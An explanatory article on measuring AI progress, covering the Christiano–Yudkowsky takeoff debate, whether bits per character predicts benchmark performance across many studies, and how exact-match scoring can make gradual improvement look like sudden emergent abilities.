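| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, expected | Year 4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
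| Tasks solved | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 5% |

Bits per character had been falling by 0.05 a year and then fell by 0.15 in one year. That is three years of progress at the earlier rate, so the model is two years ahead of the trend on this metric. The task score had been rising by 0.1 points a year and then rose by 4.7 in one year. That is 47 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the same model is 46 years ahead on the task score.

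The larger number is sensitive to small changes in the data, because the earlier trend in the task score consists of one, two and then three solved tasks. If the third model had solved one more, the lead would fall to about 30 years, and if it had solved one fewer, the lead would roughly double. Such a trend would probably fail AI Impacts' test for robustness. An exponential curve from the first point to the third puts the model only about four years ahead, because a score that triples every two years needs about five more years to go from 0.3% to 5%.

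The smaller number has a different weakness in that it could never have been very large. If the entropy floor of the corpus is 0.6 bits per character, a perfect predictor in year four would have been only seven years ahead of the trend, compared with 996 years for a perfect score on the tasks. On a linear trend in bits per character, no model in this example could have produced even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

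### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

The argument about GPT-3 grew out of a debate about how suddenly AI will transform the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected the change to be fairly gradual. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, expected it to be abrupt. They published a transcript of their discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

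Christiano argues that when a technology is worth a lot of money, many people compete to improve it, and they find the easy improvements before anyone can make a large jump. He therefore expects large jumps mainly in areas where few people are working. He explains AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, this way: individual programmers had led computer Go until a large laboratory took an interest. He expects enormous investment in AI before it becomes powerful enough to transform the world, so he expects its usefulness to grow in steps that people can extrapolate. He predicts that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

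Yudkowsky agrees that one can always find some quantity that changed continuously, but he denies that the effects must then be continuous too. In his view, a system with 95% of the technology of a later one need not have even 10% of its impact, and he cites chimpanzees and humans as an example. He also cites the nuclear chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Over 5,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/150 of its initial strength, while one with a factor of 1.001, only 0.2% higher, grows about 150-fold.

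Both arguments leave open which quantity to plot. When Christiano suggested comparing AI systems from 2021 and 2022 to see how fast the field was moving, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano proposed several measures, including the quality of results for a fixed amount of money and, for Go, Elo gain per year. He later wondered whether the hard part was combining many tasks into one measure that people care about, and Yudkowsky largely agreed.

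### The argument over the Penn Treebank graph

In the comments on the published debate, Matthew Barnett proposed measuring progress by language models' results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. He plotted the results of successive models and found that GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but not shockingly so. He estimated that the field would have reached the same score one or two years later at the ordinary rate of progress. Barnett suggested that OpenAI had seen an opportunity to use a lot of computing power and get about two years ahead of everyone else. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces the graph and parts of the argument that followed.

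The most forceful reply came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for his essays on scaling neural networks. He argued that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its Penn Treebank score. In his view, we can't tell from the scores that a model at 0.80 bits per character will be useful, one at 0.90 largely useless, and one at 0.95 a toy. Even people at OpenAI who believed in scaling could not have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters.

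Gwern illustrated this with an imaginary interview of a forecaster who has a straight line on a graph. The interviewer asks at what score a model could hack computers, which ability will appear next, and how much money another 0.01-bit improvement will earn. The forecaster can't answer and can only say when the line will reach a given score. When asked why he chose bits per character, he admits that researchers picked it from thousands of metrics after seeing that better models had better scores.

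Gwern also objected to treating a continued trend as unremarkable. Progress on a metric typically comes from a series of methods, each of which improves quickly and then levels off, so the trend continues only if someone finds the next method. Go programs based on tree search alone had stagnated before AlphaGo and never reached the level of human champions. He made the same complaint about AI Impacts' work on ImageNet, since the older image-recognition methods did not go on to solve the benchmark. AI Impacts' formula compares a result with the earlier trend but does not estimate what would have happened without the invention, so AlexNet could have been indispensable even though it was less than ten years ahead of that trend.

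Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. He called it a kind of "shell game" to point to smooth trends in one quantity and then predict gradual change in another when no one knows how the two are related. If we had watched AI develop on several other planets, he wrote, we might know where along the smooth curves the important abilities appear. Another commenter gave the example of Go. If someone plots the Elo ratings of Go programs and draws a horizontal line at the level of human professionals, they can use the smooth curve to predict when programs will suddenly start winning. In 2021, nobody could draw such lines on the Penn Treebank graph for hacking or commercial success.

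Astral Codex Ten extends the graph to about 2027, when it predicts a score of 0.62, and notes that nobody knows when an AI will be able to invent superweapons. (The post calls this score a perplexity, but perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the unit is presumably bits per character.)

### Defences of the smooth metric

One commenter defended bits per character as a continuous version of the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the game, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine either passes or fails, so the game is a poor measure of machines that are far from passing. Bits per character measures the same kind of imitation by degrees. Mathematically, the gap between a model's score and the entropy floor determines how much text an ideal judge would need to tell the model from a human.

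Turing's reasons for caring about imitation predate language models by decades, which partly answers the charge that researchers chose the metric after the fact. Even after the fact, researchers can reasonably adopt a metric because it separated good models from bad ones, as long as they then test it on new models and do not count the original observations again as evidence for it.

The imitation game justifies the endpoint of the bits-per-character scale better than it justifies the intermediate scores. Gwern accepts that a model that predicted human text perfectly would be indistinguishable from a human writer, but he compares learning this from the score to hearing a revolver click and concluding that the chamber was empty, which is true but comes too late. A model that has not reached that point may be weak in any number of places. Suppose a difficult question appears once in every 100,000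 characters, and a model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 1/1024 when 1/2 was possible. It uses 9 more bits than necessary on the answer, which adds only 0.00009 to its bits per character. Even if someone cared only about those questions, the difference would be narrower than the line on most graphs.

The same defender compared the Penn Treebank trend to the steady growth in the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Nobody could have used that graph to predict the transistor density at which the iPhone would appear. But people could tell from it that more progress was coming and that much cheaper computing would have large effects. That kind of information may help someone decide whether to prepare for more capable AI, even without a date for any particular ability.

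Christiano called Yudkowsky's "shell game" objection "totally bogus". He said he was happy to make gradualist predictions about benchmarks, the jobs AI does and what people pay for it, and that Yudkowsky should propose another measure if he thought none of these captured what mattered. Another commenter doubted that many task scores would jump while loss improved smoothly. He cited a paper on a Google chatbot in which human ratings of its replies rose almost linearly as perplexity fell, but acknowledged that arithmetic might be an exception.

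In a further reply, a commenter explained how arithmetic ability could surprise people even if it rose along a smooth curve as models grew. Developers train models at only a few widely separated sizes, so the next one may land halfway up the curve without warning. The commenter believed this had happened with GPT-3.

The defenders also asked the critics to name a jump in advance and bet on it. After the fact, it is easy to find some metric on which a model looks discontinuous, so a list of past surprises does not show that trends are useless for prediction. Yudkowsky replied that the important events were milestones, which are difficult to define beforehand. He could say that GPT-3 had started to be useful with only a well-written prompt, but people could hardly bet on that. Gwern's side challenged the gradualists in a similar way, pointing out that none of them seemed to have predicted GPT-3's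 abilities from its expected score. Even predictions of scores had gone badly. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus overestimated the best Penn Treebank result of 2019, though mostly because the question was badly specified.

Months later, the two men did agree to bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a certain date. Yudkowsky thought this a little more likely than Christiano did. The outcome can be only weak evidence for either view, because the two men had given it similar odds.

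### How much more computing would the older method need?

In the same debates, on 3 November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Its creators reported scores nearly three times as high as the previous best. Yudkowsky considered that number meaningless as a measure of how far ahead the program was, as he did the percentage by which GPT-3 had reduced GPT-2's loss. He wanted to measure the lead by how many more frames, or how much more computation, the older method would have needed to reach the same performance.

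Christiano agreed that the number of frames was the natural unit. Gwern guessed the older method would have needed about four times as many frames, though Christiano suspected the number was higher. They still disagreed about what this implied. Christiano guessed the field had recently improved perhaps fourfold one year and twofold the next, so he did not find another fourfold improvement astonishing. He also thought a jump there was weak evidence against his view because so few people worked on the problem.

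The calculation for language models starts with the older method's scaling curve. If the new method reaches some score with computing power C_new, and the older one would need C_old to match it, the catch-up factor is C_old / C_new. Suppose again that the entropy floor is 0.6 bits per character and that every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the older method's remaining gap. With equal compute, the new method scores 0.80 and the older one 0.85. Their gaps are 0.20 and 0.25, so the older method needs ten times the compute to catch up. Years later, another method might score 0.64 where its predecessor scores 0.65 with the same compute. The gaps are then 0.04 and 0.05, so the catch-up factor is again ten, although the difference in bits is only a fifth as large.

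The main advantage of this unit is that it does not require equal intervals on the score, because we use the score only to check that two models have reached the same level. Replacing bits per character with perplexity, or taking the logarithm of a benchmark score, therefore leaves the catch-up factor unchanged. In the invented example, the two-year and 46-year leads could be the same factor. They will be if the task score depends only on bits per character, because the older method will then solve 5% of the tasks exactly when it reaches 0.85 bits per character. If the older method needs more compute to solve 5% of the tasks than to reach 0.85, the new method has improved at the tasks by more than its loss explains.

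The comparison may have no finite answer if the older method levels off before reaching the target. Rohin Shah, another participant in the discussion, noted that learning curves on Atari games often level off, while those of the GPT models are much more regular. For large models, researchers usually have to extrapolate the older curve, since few people would pay to train an outdated design at full scale.

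The answer for GPT-3 also depends on what we mean by the older method. GPT-3 largely kept GPT-2's design and made it much bigger. With GPT-3's budget, the older design would have done about as well, so the catch-up factor for the method is close to one. GPT-3's lead came mostly from spending, as Barnett had suggested. The catch-up factor separates the effect of a better method from that of a bigger budget, but it does not meet Gwern's objection, because nobody can predict from a factor of ten in compute which abilities will result. Christiano had earlier proposed tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky replied that this would be "cool to measure" but was not obviously relevant to anything important.

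Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this idea to over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on the Penn Treebank and WikiText. They fitted a scaling law in which later models make better use of their parameters and training data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A catch-up factor of ten is about 3.3 halvings, so it corresponds to about 27 months of progress in methods, or 17 to 47 months across the confidence interval.

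*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made a similar estimate in 2025 from benchmark results instead of perplexity, and found faster but broadly consistent progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues challenged the assumption that each improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. They took a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 from the work of Ho and colleagues. When they tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. They attributed most of the rest to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute.

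This happens when two methods' scaling laws have different exponents. Suppose the older method's gap to the floor shrinks as C^(−0.05) and the newer one's as C^(−0.06). To match the newer method at compute C, the older one needs compute proportional to C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2. The catch-up factor is therefore proportional to C^0.2, and grows tenfold whenever C grows by a factor of 100,000. A university group with a few processors and a company with a large data centre could both measure the newer method's lead correctly and get very different answers.

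## Evidence that bits per character tracks capability

When people argued about GPT-3, nobody could tell which abilities went with a given score in bits per character. Developers have since released many language models that anyone can run, so researchers can measure how well each one compresses text and compare the result with its benchmark scores. Better compression usually goes with higher scores when the models differ widely in quality, but among similar models the relationship is often weak and sometimes reversed.

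### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test. It compared bits per character with scores on 12 benchmarks for 31 public models, which had between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters. The models came from different organisations and had different tokenizers, designs and training data. The researchers ran the 19 general-purpose models on every benchmark, and the 12 models specialised in code or mathematics only on the benchmarks in their own area. For each area, they measured bits per character on a matching body of text.

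| Area | Text to compress | Some of the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages, September–October 2023 | HellaSwag, TriviaQA, MMLU |
| Coding | GitHub code, June–September 2023 | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers, September–October 2023 | GSM8K, MATH |

Each body of text had roughly 100 million characters, although the results in the first area had stabilised by about 3 million characters. Every model used a context of 1,900 tokens, because none of the benchmark questions needed more and a longer context would have improved compression without helping on the tasks.

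The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, negative because fewer bits mean better compression. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, −0.89 for MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and −0.88 for HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. A straight line therefore accounts for about 90%, 79% and 78% of the variation in these scores, respectively (the squares of the correlations).

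Huang and colleagues suggest a different reason for each of the two weaker results. The models' average score on HellaSwag was above 80%, which left little room for differences between them. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, which differ from typical web pages. When the researchers measured compression on textbooks instead, the correlation with MMLU strengthened to −0.93.

The researchers used the newest text available so that the models were unlikely to have memorised it in training, which would have improved their compression but not their benchmark scores. They could not check for overlap directly because developers often keep their training data secret. Jamba, one of the models, came out in 2024, so its developer could still have trained it on text from autumn 2023.

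Leaked benchmark questions cause the opposite error, because they raise the task score without improving compression of other text. The researchers looked for models that gave suspiciously high probabilities to even the least predictable words in a question. They concluded that Alibaba's Qwen models had probably trained on questions from GSM8K and MATH, and excluded those models from the correlations for mathematics. This improved the fit, because the Qwen models had scored higher than their compression predicted, but the evidence of leakage came from the word probabilities rather than the fit. DeepSeek's coding models also scored higher than their compression predicted, but the researchers had no reliable way to test for leakage in coding and kept them in.

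The correlation also depends on matching the text to the task. It was much weaker between mathematics scores and compression of web pages, and between knowledge scores and compression of code. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing short programs, scores correlated more strongly with compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers than with compression of either alone. Anyone who uses bits per character to track a capability therefore has to choose text that matches it.

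### A straight line or a curve?

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* that coding models' bits per character followed the logarithm of their benchmark scores more closely than the scores themselves. They tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. They measured compression on code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after removing near-duplicates of older code.

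In a preliminary test on the earlier study's three Python benchmarks, the researchers had found no clear relationship between compression and average score among several modern coding models. They attributed this partly to inconsistent testing. Some models could solve a problem but gave the answer in an unusable format, while others had been trained on similar questions. The researchers therefore gave every model a short round of extra training on the same 4,995 examples, to teach the answer format without adding new knowledge. On one Python benchmark, this cut the small model StarCoder2-3B's empty answers from 136 to 1.

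After this preparation, the correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the combined score was −0.956. The typical error was 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line. These errors may not be directly comparable, because the first may be in logarithms and the second in the score itself. The fit was worse for individual types of task, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python.

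The choice between a line and a curve matters most for forecasts. In an invented example, existing models solve 20% of tasks at 0.60 bits per character and 30% at 0.50. Each further reduction of 0.10 bits adds 10 percentage points if the relationship is linear, but multiplies the score by 1.5 if it is logarithmic.

| Bits per character | Score from a straight line | Score from a logarithmic fit |
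|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 9% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 13% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 68% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 101% |

Between the two known points, the forecasts are almost identical. At 0.55 bits they are 25% and 24.5%, a difference far too small to detect when the typical error is about three points. At 0.30 bits they are 18 points apart. If 0.30 were the entropy floor, a perfect predictor would solve only half of the tasks under one forecast and two thirds under the other. Both rules eventually fail, because the straight line gives negative scores to models weaker than those in the table and the logarithmic fit goes above 100%.

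Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was the tail of a logarithmic curve. With score on the horizontal axis and bits per character on the vertical, such a curve becomes flatter and straighter as the score rises, so it could look like a line in a study of only high-scoring models. But the two studies also used different benchmarks. Adding many hard questions to a benchmark lowers the scores of weak models more than those of strong models, which bends the relationship even if no model changes. Neither shape shows that equal reductions in bits per character are equal gains in ability, because equal differences in benchmark scores don't represent equal gains in ability either.

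### One network design, 85 tokenizers

The correlation nearly disappears among models that differ mainly in their tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo used a public collection of models in which one 24-layer network was trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. The models had between 0.98 and 1.60 billion parameters because larger vocabularies need more parameters. For each benchmark, the researchers measured bits per byte on the problems and their reference answers, so the compression and task scores came from the same material.

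| Benchmark | Task | Correlation | Strongest possible given the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | Write short Python programs | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Complete Python functions | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The last column accounts for chance differences between training runs. These differences make scores noisy, so even a perfect measure of ability would correlate imperfectly with them. The researchers used repeated runs to estimate the highest correlation possible despite this noise. Every observed correlation was less than half that estimate, so noise does not fully explain why the correlations were low.

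Tomasz Limisiewicz, who also studies tokenizers, objected to measuring compression on the benchmark's own text. He argued for using a held-out part of the training mixture, where bits per byte gives a good though imperfect early signal. The results partly support him, since the rank correlation with GSM8K was −0.65 on text of that kind. Schaeffer and Koyejo reply that the correlation for the same tokenizers was only −0.22 when they measured compression on GSM8K itself, so the stronger result cannot come from better prediction of the mathematics problems. On multilingual text, the correlation with MBPP was +0.36, so models with worse compression tended to write better programs.

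Someone who only wants to pick a good model can use the −0.65 correlation without knowing what causes it, but an unexplained correlation may fail when developers change how they train models. The same risk applies to the study of 31 models, which also compared compression of one kind of text with performance on another.

A comparison between models that read tokens and models that read single bytes supports the same conclusion. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds with 717 million parameters on the same amount of text. For ordinary left-to-right models, the curves of bits per byte against training data were nearly identical. Yet the token model scored higher on all seven benchmarks, averaging 46.2% against 44.2%, a small difference that was barely visible in bits per byte.

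### Format, decision and rendering

A model can spend fewer bits on a correct answer without becoming more likely to choose it. Schaeffer and Koyejo explain this by splitting the code length of the answer into three parts:

bits for the answer = −log2 P(format) − log2 P(decision) − log2 P(rendering)

P(format) is the probability that the model responds with one of the available options. P(decision) is the probability that it picks the correct option, given that it picks one. P(rendering) is the probability that it uses the exact wording of the reference answer, given that it picks the correct option. The product of the three is the probability of the reference answer, so the bits for the three parts add up to the bits for the whole answer.

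In an invented example, two models answer a question with four options, and the correct option can be worded in several ways.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of format | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| Probability of correct decision | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| Probability of exact wording | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| Total | 7 bits | 5 bits |
| Highest probability of any wrong option | 0.3 | 0.4 |
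| Result | Right | Wrong |

Model B has the better compression score because it is more likely to give one of the options. A multiple-choice test compares only the options with one another, so this advantage doesn't count, and model B gets the question wrong.

The researchers measured the split on 49 trained models with different tokenizers. They used four multiple-choice benchmarks where each option has only one wording, so the rendering part is zero. They scored each benchmark both by the option's letter and by its full text, and analysed two collections of models separately, for a total of 16 comparisons. In all 16, the format part accounted for more of the difference in bits per byte than the decision part did. When models had to give the full text, a one-bit difference in the total corresponded to a difference of only 0.03 to 0.46 bits in the decision part.

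The decision part sometimes tracked accuracy much more closely than the total did. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its rank correlation with accuracy across 24 tokenizers was −0.89, compared with −0.37 for the total. On HellaSwag the correlations were −0.94 and −0.81. On MMLU the two were about equally informative, at −0.43 and −0.47.

People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and an older language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model that is good at predicting human writing has an advantage even if it doesn't understand the passage. Without the passages, the models still picked the correct ending 31% of the time, compared with 36% with them and 25% by guessing. The earlier correlation of −0.88 between bits per character and HellaSwag scores may therefore partly reflect how the benchmark was built.

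When a task has many correct answers, a model's bits per character depend partly on how it tends to word its answer. Two models might each have an 80% chance of writing a working program, but one usually uses the reference solution's variable names and the other prefers its own. They are equally good at the task, yet their bits on the reference solution differ. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that any score that rewards only the true probabilities of the exact text has this problem, because it must give different results to models that differ only in wording.

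### Equal loss, unequal results

Loss can be a very good guide to task performance when developers keep the training recipe the same. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. Their scores on a task fall on a single curve when plotted against loss, though for most tasks they lie on separate curves when plotted against computing power. The same pattern appears in Pythia, a public series of models, on all six benchmarks tested.

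*LLMs on the Line* (2025) suggests that the training data is the main thing to hold constant. In its experiments, changing the training data had a large effect on the relationship between loss on that data and loss on other tasks, while even drastic changes to the network design had little effect. The experiments measured loss on those tasks, so they do not guarantee that models with the same loss will also give the same number of correct answers.

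A model can have a lower loss than another and still be less accurate, because loss also depends on confidence. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 90% of the time, so its loss is 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 1.32, or about 0.80 bits per question. The other always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. The second model has the lower loss although it makes twice as many mistakes. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

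Experiments have also found that models with the same loss can perform differently on tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that task accuracy kept improving after the loss stopped falling. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same loss. On three artificial sets of training text, the gains were 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0%, measured with a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state. This conflicts with the single curve for models of different sizes, though the tasks and the performance measure also differed.

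Small choices in training can also weaken the link between loss and capability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models within five groups. Models in a group share a family, size and amount of data, and differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower loss before further training on reasoning tasks usually did better afterwards, but in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse.

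Perplexity's most striking failure is in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025). They made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model and trained each version further on three kinds of task. The version with the lower perplexity did better in only 33% to 38% of the 1,225 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Much of this failure probably comes from differences in how the versions were trained. Some were trained only to predict the next token, while others were also trained to fill in missing passages. That extra training can help on later tasks without improving next-token prediction, which was what the perplexity measured. When Zeng and colleagues instead measured perplexity on missing passages, the version with lower perplexity was the better one in 61% to 70% of pairs. The experiment is strong evidence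 against using next-token perplexity to compare models with different training objectives, and weaker evidence against using it to compare models trained with the same recipe.

### Why the correlation depends on the range of models

A correlation of −0.95 across many models and one of −0.3 among similar models can both come from the same relationship. Suppose a straight line predicts benchmark scores from bits per character with a typical error of 3 points. If the models vary so much in compression that their predicted scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, the size of the correlation is

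9 / √(9² + 3²) ≈ 0.95

If the models are so alike that their predicted scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it is

1 / √(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.32

The weak correlations among the 85 tokenizers do not contradict the strong ones across the 31 public models, because the slope and the errors are the same in both cases and only the variety of models differs.

The correlation across very different models may also come largely from a common cause, since larger models trained on more data tend both to compress better and to score higher. Similarly, taller children in a school tend to read better because they tend to be older, but height is almost useless for predicting who reads best within one class. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that two compression metrics were almost unrelated among models of the same size, but pooling models of different sizes produced the correlation of 0.989 between them.

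A narrow range weakens a correlation but does not reverse it, so it cannot explain results that are consistently worse than chance, such as those for the 50 versions of one model. A reversal requires something, such as a change of training objective, that improves compression while harming task performance, or vice versa.

Bits per character is therefore most useful for tracking progress over long periods in which models improve a lot and developers train them in similar ways. It is much less useful for deciding which of two leading models released in the same month is better. It can also mislead over long periods if developers start to improve their models by other means.

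### After pretraining

Developers now do much of their work after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning has it attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. Neither method is designed to make the model better at predicting ordinary human text. Huang and colleagues excluded models trained in these ways from their study because such models are no longer general-purpose compressors.

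A graph of bits per character that included post-trained models could make models look worse just when they became more useful. *Float8@2bits* (2026), a study of how to store models in less memory, reports perplexity and task scores for two versions of one of Meta's models. On a standard set of web pages, Llama 3.3 70B had a perplexity of 6.87, slightly worse than the 6.74 of the earlier Llama 3.1 70B. These perplexities are comparable because both versions use the same tokenizer. Yet the newer model scored 50.4% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, up from 41.5% for the earlier one. Its MMLU score was about a point lower, so it was not better at everything.

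The mismatch can be larger across model families. In the same study, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had a perplexity of 10.78 on the web pages, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 9.75. But Qwen3 scored 42.6% on GPQA and Llama scored 30.8%. The perplexities are not strictly comparable because the two models have different tokenizers. Correcting for that would probably widen the perplexity gap, since Taylor and McCoy's correction for an earlier Qwen model raised its perplexity.

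Perplexity still tracks performance when researchers degrade a single post-trained model by compressing it. As *Float8@2bits* stores Llama 3.1 8B with fewer bits per parameter, the model's perplexity on the web pages rises from 9.75 to 10.11, 11.11 and finally 17.95. Its average score on four benchmarks falls from 64.4% to 64.3%, 59.6% and finally 34.2%.

Bits per character also does not capture gains from longer reasoning. Some models write thousands of tokens of intermediate work before they answer, and may do better if allowed to write more. Bits per character measures how well a model predicts each token of a given text without such work. A model that solves 40% of problems with a short chain of reasoning and 70% with a long one therefore has the same bits per character in both cases. Giving a model access to a calculator or a search engine also leaves its bits per character unchanged,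 even if it can then solve more problems.

In principle, we could include the reasoning by measuring the probability that the model eventually gives the right answer. That would require adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that leads there, and there are far too many to list. In practice, we can run the model many times and count how often it succeeds, but this gives an ordinary success rate, which no longer measures compression.

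Developers can instead measure the model before post-training, when bits per character still has its usual meaning. But the experiments with weight decay and with the 50 versions suggest that a better score before post-training doesn't always lead to a better final model. This measurement also leaves out everything that post-training adds.

Outsiders often cannot measure a model's bits per character, because they need the model's probability for each token of a text they have chosen. They can get these probabilities if the developer releases the model or runs a service that returns them. If the service returns only written replies, they would have to estimate each probability by asking for many continuations. A token with a probability of 1/1,000 would appear about once in a thousand attempts, so a reliable estimate would take many thousands of attempts for a single token. They could also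 have the model play Shannon's guessing game, but that gives only a range for bits per character, usually a wide one. The broad studies of compression and capability have all used models that anyone can download, so their correlations have not been tested on models whose developers keep these probabilities private.

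## How all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look sudden

A benchmark score can stay near zero while loss falls steadily, then climb steeply from one size of model to the next. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes an early example in arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models followed a similar curve on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%.

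*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such results, many of them from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced set of more than 200 benchmarks. In one case, developers badly misjudged a flat curve. The Word in Context test requires a model to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

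The size at which an ability appeared also varied between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not.

Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, they found that its loss on the correct answers was already falling among the small models, whose scores were flat. They noted that exact match could hide gradual progress on long answers, but considered this an incomplete explanation. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring was the main cause of the reported jumps.

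### Ten correct tokens in a row

The argument begins with a scaling law. Suppose a model with N parameters has an average loss per token of ℓ = (N/c)^(−a) on the correct answers to some task, where c and a are positive constants. With the loss in nats, the probability of a correct token is p = e^(−ℓ). If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

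p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). This is roughly the token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. The table shows both measures for answers of ten tokens, using the exponent a = 1/2 for illustration.

| Relative model size | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected wrong tokens |
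|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 43 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 180 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 4,800 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The model makes two fewer errors per answer when p rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and two fewer again when p rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Its exact-match score rises by less than 3 percentage points in the first step and by 32 in the second. As with the chess ratings, anyone with the formulas can compute each column from any other. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores of the two smallest models would have little reason to expect the third model's score.

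### How steep can the curve be?

Longer answers delay the rise in exact match. To get half of all answers right, a model needs a per-token accuracy of p = 0.933 for ten-token answers and 0.993 for hundred-token answers.

Longer answers do not make the rise any steeper on a graph with a logarithmic size axis. Multiplying L by ten has the same effect on the formula as multiplying the loss by ten, which moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. For the score to rise from 10% to 90%, the total loss on the answer has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105 nats, a factor of about 22. With the exponent in the table, this takes about 480 times as many parameters whether the answer has one token or a thousand. The rise may still look more sudden for long answers, because the flat part of the curve then falls among models that people have tested, while for short answers it may fall among models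 too small for anyone to have tested.

How steeply exact match rises therefore depends on how quickly the loss on the task falls. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the loss takes roughly 90 times the computing power, so a 22-fold reduction would take about 500 million times the computing power. If loss on arithmetic fell that slowly, exact match would rise too gradually to look sudden.

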